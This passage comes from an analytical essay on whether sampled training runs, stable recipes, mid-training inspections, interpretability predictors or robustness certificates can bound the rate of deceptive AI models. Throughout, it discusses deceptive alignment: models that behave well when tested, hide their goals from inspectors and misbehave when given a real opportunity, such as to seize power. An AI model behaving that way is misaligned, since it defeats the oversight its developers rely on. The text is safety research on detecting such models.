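For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that rule to surgeons who report operations without complications.

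| Runs, none of them bad | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 278 | 1.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% |
| 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The largest published set of 7-billion-parameter models trained from different seeds has ten runs. If all ten passed a perfect test for deception, the true rate of deceptive models could still be about one in four. Yang and Park could do 278 pretraining runs only because their models were tiny, and even if all 278 passed, the upper limit on that rate would be above 1%.

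Their results also show how easily a small sample can miss a rare outcome, here a desirable one. Only 3 of the 278 models scored 40% or more on the questions that mixed cities from both groups. At that rate, ten runs would include no such model about 90% of the time, and a hundred runs would include none about a third of the time. Even with all 278 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3.1%.

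Aviation software has the same problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that for a system meant to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. They also considered fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate, but under the model they used, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would still take tens of thousands of years or more. Extrapolation would be even less reliable for training runs, because changing the recipe after a bad run may change the outcome distribution in other ways.

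The limits in the table assume a perfect test. If the test detects a bad model with probability s, then p in the formula becomes s·p, and the upper limit rises by a factor of 1/s. With 278 clean runs, the upper limit is 2.1% if the test detects half of all bad models, but the runs rule out nothing if it detects only one in a hundred. For a deceptive model, s may well be close to zero, because such a model behaves well specifically when it seems to be under test.

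Sampling is much better at refuting a guarantee than at confirming one. If π(B) were one in a million and training followed π, 278 runs would contain a bad model only about 0.03% of the time, so one confirmed case would be strong evidence that the premise is false. Sampling can also easily detect a high rate of bad models, given enough runs. In the clustered example, 278 runs would almost certainly include a bad model, although ten runs would contain none 82% of the time.

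### Which guarantee each kind of path dependence damages

Outcomes can vary across runs while their distribution stays fixed, as the stars and moons example showed, so variation doesn't undermine a correct guarantee about that distribution. It does rule out a claim that every run has the same outcome. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* illustrates inductive bias with shapes whose color and outline both reveal the class, where a trained network always ends up classifying by color. A single seed that led to classifying by outline would refute "always" but not "at least 99% of the time". The second claim gives only a probability for any particular model, so learning more requires examining the model itself.

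Recipe sensitivity weakens a guarantee when it is transferred from one laboratory or version to another. Each recipe has its own outcome distribution, so a bound for one carries over to the next only with a new δ or a new c. These errors accumulate, even though each change might look harmless to the people making it. Over ten successive changes to a recipe, ten distances of 0.005 can add up to 0.05, and ten ratios of 2 can multiply to 1,024, which raises a bound of one in a million to about one in a thousand.

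Fine-tuning experiments show that the relevant details can be hard to spot. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, answer length was one of them. They also tracked gradient size and the similarity between successive weight updates, but neither reliably predicted when the model's behavior was about to change. A laboratory also can't assume that results from a small model carry over to a larger one, because Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility to emergent misalignment among the eight models they fine-tuned.

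If training outcomes depend on the path, a prior that leaves out the path can't be accurate for every path. Suppose two laboratories train on the same data in three stages, one in the order X, Y, Z and the other in the order Y, X, Z. If the order of the early stages still matters at the end, the first might get a bad model 1% of the time and the second 21%. A prior conditioned only on the data assigns both the same rate, so it must be wrong by at least 10 percentage points for one of them. A bound that holds for both can't be lower than 21%, which is too loose to be useful to the laboratory with the safer order. The same argument applies to whole distributions. If two histories lead to distributions a distance d apart, no single prior π can be closer than d/2 to both.

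### Averaging over paths

A defender of the prior can reply that it was never meant to describe a single path. One can average over them:

Q(B) = Σ P(h) · Q(B|h), summing over all training histories h

P(h) is the probability that the recipe produces history h. The Pólya urn shows that an average over histories can be simple even though early draws shape each run. Hubinger also accepts this principle.

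The formula is correct, and it answers the objection that history matters within a run. But the average is now just another way of writing the outcome distribution, so it has to be worked out from the details of training rather than assumed. Hubinger's shortcut of comparing the single most plausible path to each kind of model can give the wrong answer. Suppose the only path to deception has a probability of 20%, while 20 paths lead to an aligned model, each with a probability of 3%. Comparing the best paths makes deception look almost seven times as likely as alignment, when summing over all the paths shows that alignment is three times as likely as deception.

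Rare paths are a bigger problem when ε is very small. A path that occurs once in a thousand runs and leads to a bad model half the time adds 0.05% to the average, which is 500 times a bound of one in a million. Proving that bound would require accounting for nearly every path, including many that no experiment has produced.

The average may also be the wrong quantity for the person who needs the guarantee. In the experiments of Yang and Park, the pretraining seed explained most of the variance between fine-tuned models, so models fine-tuned from one network largely share a single random draw. In an extreme case, 1% of pretrained networks would turn bad under any fine-tuning and the rest never would. The average rate would be 1%, as a correct prior would predict. But a company that fine-tunes one network for 50 products would face a 1% chance that all 50 are bad, rather than the 39.5% chance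 of at least one bad model that it would face if the models were independent. The company couldn't learn how often other pretraining runs turn out bad by fine-tuning the same network again.

### Whether the variation reaches deception

Another defense, which is formally correct, is that models can vary in many ways without varying in the one that matters. The guarantee depends only on Q(B), so Q and π can differ in every other respect as long as they give B the same total probability. For example, two recipes might never produce the same function and still both produce deceptive models in 2% of runs.

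On Hubinger's account, a deceptive model performs equally well whether it wants gold coins or stamps, so different seeds could lead to very different goals but the same deception. Carlsmith relays a related point from Katja Grace, that such a model's goal might drift from one schemer-like goal to another during training. Runs that drifted differently would have different goals, but all of them would remain in B. This kind of variation does not lower a high rate of deception.

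The best experimental support comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose models ended up about equally misaligned under different learning rate schedules. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity in similar ways on training and test prompts. If learning the training task itself produces the misbehavior, random variation between runs is less likely to yield a model that learns the task without misbehaving.

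But emergent misalignment is openly visible, and those runs shared one pretrained network. For deception, Domingues and colleagues report that their deception score rose fairly consistently across models after narrow fine-tuning. This agreement between different starting models is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict the average effect. However, they used only one seed per combination of model and dataset, so their results don't measure the spread across seeds.

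A guarantee of one in a million would need much more than a consistent average. Suppose the bad outcome occurs in 2% of runs at one laboratory and 0.01% at another. Almost all the models at both laboratories would be good, and the behavior would look stable in small experiments. Yet the rates differ by a factor of 200, and even the lower one is a hundred times the bound. This defense requires showing that Q(B) itself stays small and stable, which takes either a reliable way to recognize deceptive models or an argument that the causes of other variation can't affect deception.

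## Guarantees from stable training recipes or from checks on each model

If a prior leaves out details that affect the outcome of training, a developer can't get a guarantee from it. They could instead choose a training recipe that produces similar models on every run, inspect a model during training, or check each finished model, however it was trained.

### Making outcomes less variable

Less variation between runs helps only if the runs agree on the right behavior. In the earlier example with two clusters of runs and an overall risk of about 2%, a recipe that sent every run to the larger cluster would cut the risk to one in a million, while one that sent every run to the smaller cluster would raise it to 20%. The runs would look equally consistent in both cases.

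Both kinds of consistency appear among the parenthesis networks of Li and colleagues, who trained 30 networks for each combination of depth and weight decay. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned to compare the counts. All 30 two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay followed the nesting rule on more than half of the strings where the two rules disagree. Test accuracy did not reveal that the two groups had learned opposite rules.

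Qin and colleagues found the same problem in a second grammar task, changing past-tense sentences to the present tense. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled," the present-tense verb should agree with "zebra," but a simpler rule makes it agree with the nearest noun. Both rules worked on the training sentences because the two nouns were either both singular or both plural. Every seed was perfect on sentences of this kind. When only 5% of the training sentences were center-embedded, most seeds did worse than chance on sentences whose nouns differed in number, like the zebra example. At 50%, most seeds learned the correct rule.

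So a developer would have to show that runs agree on the unfamiliar inputs that matter, that the behavior they agree on is the intended one, and that both results hold under small changes to the recipe. Ordinary test accuracy is not evidence for any of this, because ordinary tests cover only inputs on which the competing rules give the same answer.

Fixing only one source of randomness isn't enough either. Li and colleagues trained models in each setting with five initializations and three data orders, and found that initialization and data order mattered about equally. In many settings, changing either one alone moved out-of-distribution accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by over 90. Fixing both makes a run repeatable, but shows the developer only one of the possible outcomes.

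A setting can also stabilize one property and destabilize another. Weight decay made the parenthesis networks behave more alike, and Das and colleagues found that regularization helped remove the effect of initial scale on accuracy. But Kwok and colleagues found that weight decay made small image classifiers more likely to end in different basins after a tiny change to their weights.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, tried to stabilize a language model directly. They paused the training of a model with 77 million weights, made a tiny change (nominally 10⁻⁵) to one copy, and trained both copies on the same batches for another 200 steps. After a change at step 2,000, the copies' most likely next token differed 35.7% of the time, although their loss was almost the same. The change also altered 28 of 200 answers to questions about everyday physics but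 left accuracy at 56.0%. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of these answers.

Liu and colleagues then retrained the model with a lower effective learning rate and damped optimizer averages around the most sensitive steps. Disagreement fell to 0.83%, and the validation loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03. Applying the same amount of damping where gradients were largest reduced disagreement to 0.76%, so the damping itself probably mattered more than its exact timing. These changes made training more stable, but they were tested against tiny disturbances to one run, not against new seeds. Many of the changed predictions were near ties, so the original disagreement doesn't show that the copies had learned different rules.

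A perfectly stable recipe could still produce a deceptive model that behaves well whenever someone tests it. In Hubinger's low path dependence scenario, every run produces such a model. Stability would have a large benefit, since researchers could examine one model at great expense and apply what they learned to the others. But they would first have to show that either all of the models are deceptive or none are. If every model passes every behavioral test, researchers can't tell from the results whether all, some or none of them are deceptive.

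### Checking a model during training

Hebbar and Hubinger think strong path dependence would mostly help inspections during training. If properties that form early persist, what inspectors find halfway through training will probably hold for the finished model, and the half-trained model is simpler to examine. Persistence could also help a trait such as honest answering carry over from questions people can grade to questions they can't. If path dependence is weak, late training may replace the circuits the inspectors examined.

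Accurate inspections are not enough to make interventions useful. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a case in which inspections work well on ordinary half-trained models, but adversarial training at that stage adds only shallow patches that later training erases. Strong path dependence would make such early changes more likely to last.

Path dependence would also make safety results harder to transfer between laboratories, which might have to copy each other's training procedures very precisely. This problem is worse if alignment is more sensitive to small differences than capabilities are, because a laboratory could then copy a procedure imperfectly, get an equally capable model, and notice nothing wrong. If alignment and capabilities are closely linked, an imperfect copy would also be less capable, which would give the laboratory some warning.

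Strong path dependence would also be a problem for proposals to make training follow a chosen prior, such as one that favors short programs, small circuits or fast computation. If gradient descent roughly samples from a prior, designers might be able to approximate some mixture of these. Hebbar and Hubinger think this would be almost impossible under strong path dependence. Training may have no path to the solution that the prior favors, or other features may form faster and remove the pressure to build it.

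#### How early the outcome is readable

The basin experiments of Frankle and colleagues suggest that some outcomes settle within the first fifth of training. Kwok and colleagues found that changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale at the start of training reliably separated two copies of a small classifier. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point, separating the copies took a change of about 10%.

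However, training can determine an outcome long before anyone knows how to detect it. In Yang and Park's artificial world, pretraining largely determined which models would later generalize, but errors on the pretraining tasks didn't distinguish those models from the others at any of 42 checkpoints.

Examining the models' internal activity worked better. Yang and Park gave each pretrained model questions from the new task and fitted a linear readout to recover the correct angle from its internal activity. The 10% of models with the best readouts included 7 of the 15 that later generalized best, compared with 2 in the 10% with the lowest loss. The method still missed more than half of the 15, and with so few good models, its advantage over the loss is uncertain. It also needed example questions with known answers, which would be hard to obtain for a question like what a model will do when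 it can seize power.

An early check can also identify a model's current rule correctly but fail to predict its final one. Most of the one-layer parenthesis networks seemed to go through a phase in which they judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol. Those trained with weight decay later switched to comparing the counts. Networks that learned the nesting rule often settled on it long after their accuracy on familiar strings had leveled off.

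There is also no fixed step after which checks can safely stop. In three runs of 5,000 steps by Liu and colleagues, the checkpoints they selected as most sensitive were at steps 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500. Their sensitivity score was a weaker guide than the learning rate alone. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the score had a correlation of 0.64 with how far the next updates of the two copies diverged, compared with 0.98 for the learning rate.

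Inspections for deception are hard to time. Before a model understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide its goals, but on Hubinger's account those goals are only crude proxies, which could develop into the goals of either an aligned or a deceptive model. Once it understands training, its goals are better evidence of how it will turn out, but it may also hide them by behaving well during inspections. An inspection would therefore cover deception only if inspectors could predict from the early proxies how the model will turn out, or could read its goals from its internals. Nobody has shown that either is possible in a large model.

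### Predicting behavior from a finished model's internals

Checks on finished models don't depend on training runs reaching similar outcomes or on early properties persisting through training. Li and colleagues tested whether a network's internals on familiar strings predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones.

Their 270 parenthesis networks give their answer at a marker that ends the string. At that point, each attention head spreads its attention over the earlier symbols. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to position j. If

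o(j) < c(j)

at any position, the string isn't properly nested. In "())(", this happens at the third symbol, where there have been two closing parentheses and only one opening one. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates such violations from all other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to follow the nesting rule on most unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head. None of the one-layer networks had such a head or learned the rule.

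Li and colleagues then tested predictions on networks that they had held out. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random network from the nesting cluster above a random network from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5:

| Information used | Held-out networks, settings already seen | Held-out networks, new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
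| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, knowing the recipe was more useful than looking inside the network. With a new recipe, knowing it was almost useless, but looking inside the network still helped somewhat. This is encouraging for anyone worried about recipe sensitivity, although 0.73 is far from reliable.

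The second test is closer to the problem of random seeds, because the models differed essentially only in their seeds. Li and colleagues took 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions and looked for heads that attend strongly to the main auxiliary verb just before the model starts the question. Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly used the correct hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences. But the published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so, so finding the head adds only a little confidence that a model will use the rule.

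A feature can also predict a rule without helping to carry it out. Li and colleagues forced every head in the parenthesis networks to spread its attention evenly. In networks whose heads consistently attended to violations, this weakened the nesting behavior, as expected. But it strengthened the behavior in networks with heads that attend to violations only when the string's last position is a violation, so these heads had been weakening the behavior they predict. The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average, so tests on familiar inputs would have revealed little about what the heads do on other inputs.

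Li and colleagues argue that prediction is valuable even without a causal explanation. That seems right for ordinary reliability, but the lack of an explanation is a weakness in a safety check, because a correlation found in one group of models could disappear in the next.

This is still the most promising of these approaches for a model that behaves well in tests, because inspectors don't have to give it a convincing opportunity to misbehave. But the method is hard to calibrate. Li and colleagues could confirm that the attention heads they studied were informative because they had hundreds of networks, and strings that revealed which rule each network had learned. For deception, researchers would need models they know are deceptive, and models deliberately trained to deceive might look different inside from ones that became deceptive by accident.

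### Proving properties of a finished model

The robustness certificates mentioned earlier are mathematical proofs about one finished model. For a given image x, a certificate establishes that

class(x′) = class(x) for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

The verification software computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for all of these images. The proof doesn't depend on the seed or on any assumption about training.

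How many images receive a certificate does depend on the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* describes ten small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten trained to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The verifier had up to five minutes for each of 100 test images per network. To see whether a robust seed stays robust, the study split the images into two halves and correlated the numbers of certificates. These are some of the results:

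| Images | ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 98.9% |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 98.6% |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 96.6% |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 31.1% |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 73.3% |

The accuracy of the digit networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because training stopped as soon as a network reached 99.4% accuracy. Some networks may therefore have trained longer than others, which could also have affected their robustness.

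The table suggests why robust seeds stayed robust more reliably on the digits than on the Mars pictures. With 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points, even if all ten Mars networks were equally robust and their results on different images were independent. The observed standard deviation at ε = 0.0006 was 5.9 points, which leaves little real difference between seeds to carry over to the other half. The digit networks varied far more than chance would explain, and their ranking carried over almost perfectly. With only ten networks, a correlation of 31.1% is also compatible with true values from about −40% to 79%.

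A developer could respond by choosing the seed with the most certificates. The study objects that this treats the seed as a setting to tune and gives little confidence that the network has learned the underlying structure of the task. That is a good reason not to expect the same share of certificates on new images. It doesn't invalidate the proofs the chosen network already has, which hold however the developer picked it. (They can still fail through rounding errors. In one benchmark designed to expose these, 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong.)

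These certificates would not rule out deception. They show that an answer stays the same under tiny changes to an input, not that the answer is right, and they apply only near the images someone checked. A model that behaves well in tests could be certified at every test input and still misbehave when it has a real opportunity, because the input presenting that opportunity would differ from the test inputs by much more than ε. A useful proof would need to cover all such opportunities and include a formal definition of misbehavior.

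### Combining the approaches

A developer could combine all of these approaches. Even stable recipes and early inspections are compatible, since every run could go through the same stages and settle early in training.

How much a check adds depends on how often it passes bad models. Let q be the share of bad models that a recipe produces, m the chance that a bad model passes the check, and g the chance that a good one does. Among the models that pass, the share of bad ones is

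qm / (qm + (1 − q)g)

With q = 2%, m = 10% and g = 90%, the share falls to 0.23%. If a better recipe also cuts q to 0.2%, the share falls to about 0.02%, so the benefits of the recipe and the check multiply. A second check multiplies the benefit again only if it catches models that the first one misses.

In the question-formation experiment, a check based on attention heads would pass about 54% of the models with the wrong rule and 85% of those with the right one. Keeping only the models that pass would reduce the share with the wrong rule from 33% to 24%. A purely behavioral test could pass close to 100% of deceptive models. If 2% of models were deceptive and the test passed 90% of the good ones, the share of deceptive models among those kept would rise slightly, to 2.2%, because the test would reject some good models and almost none of the deceptive ones.
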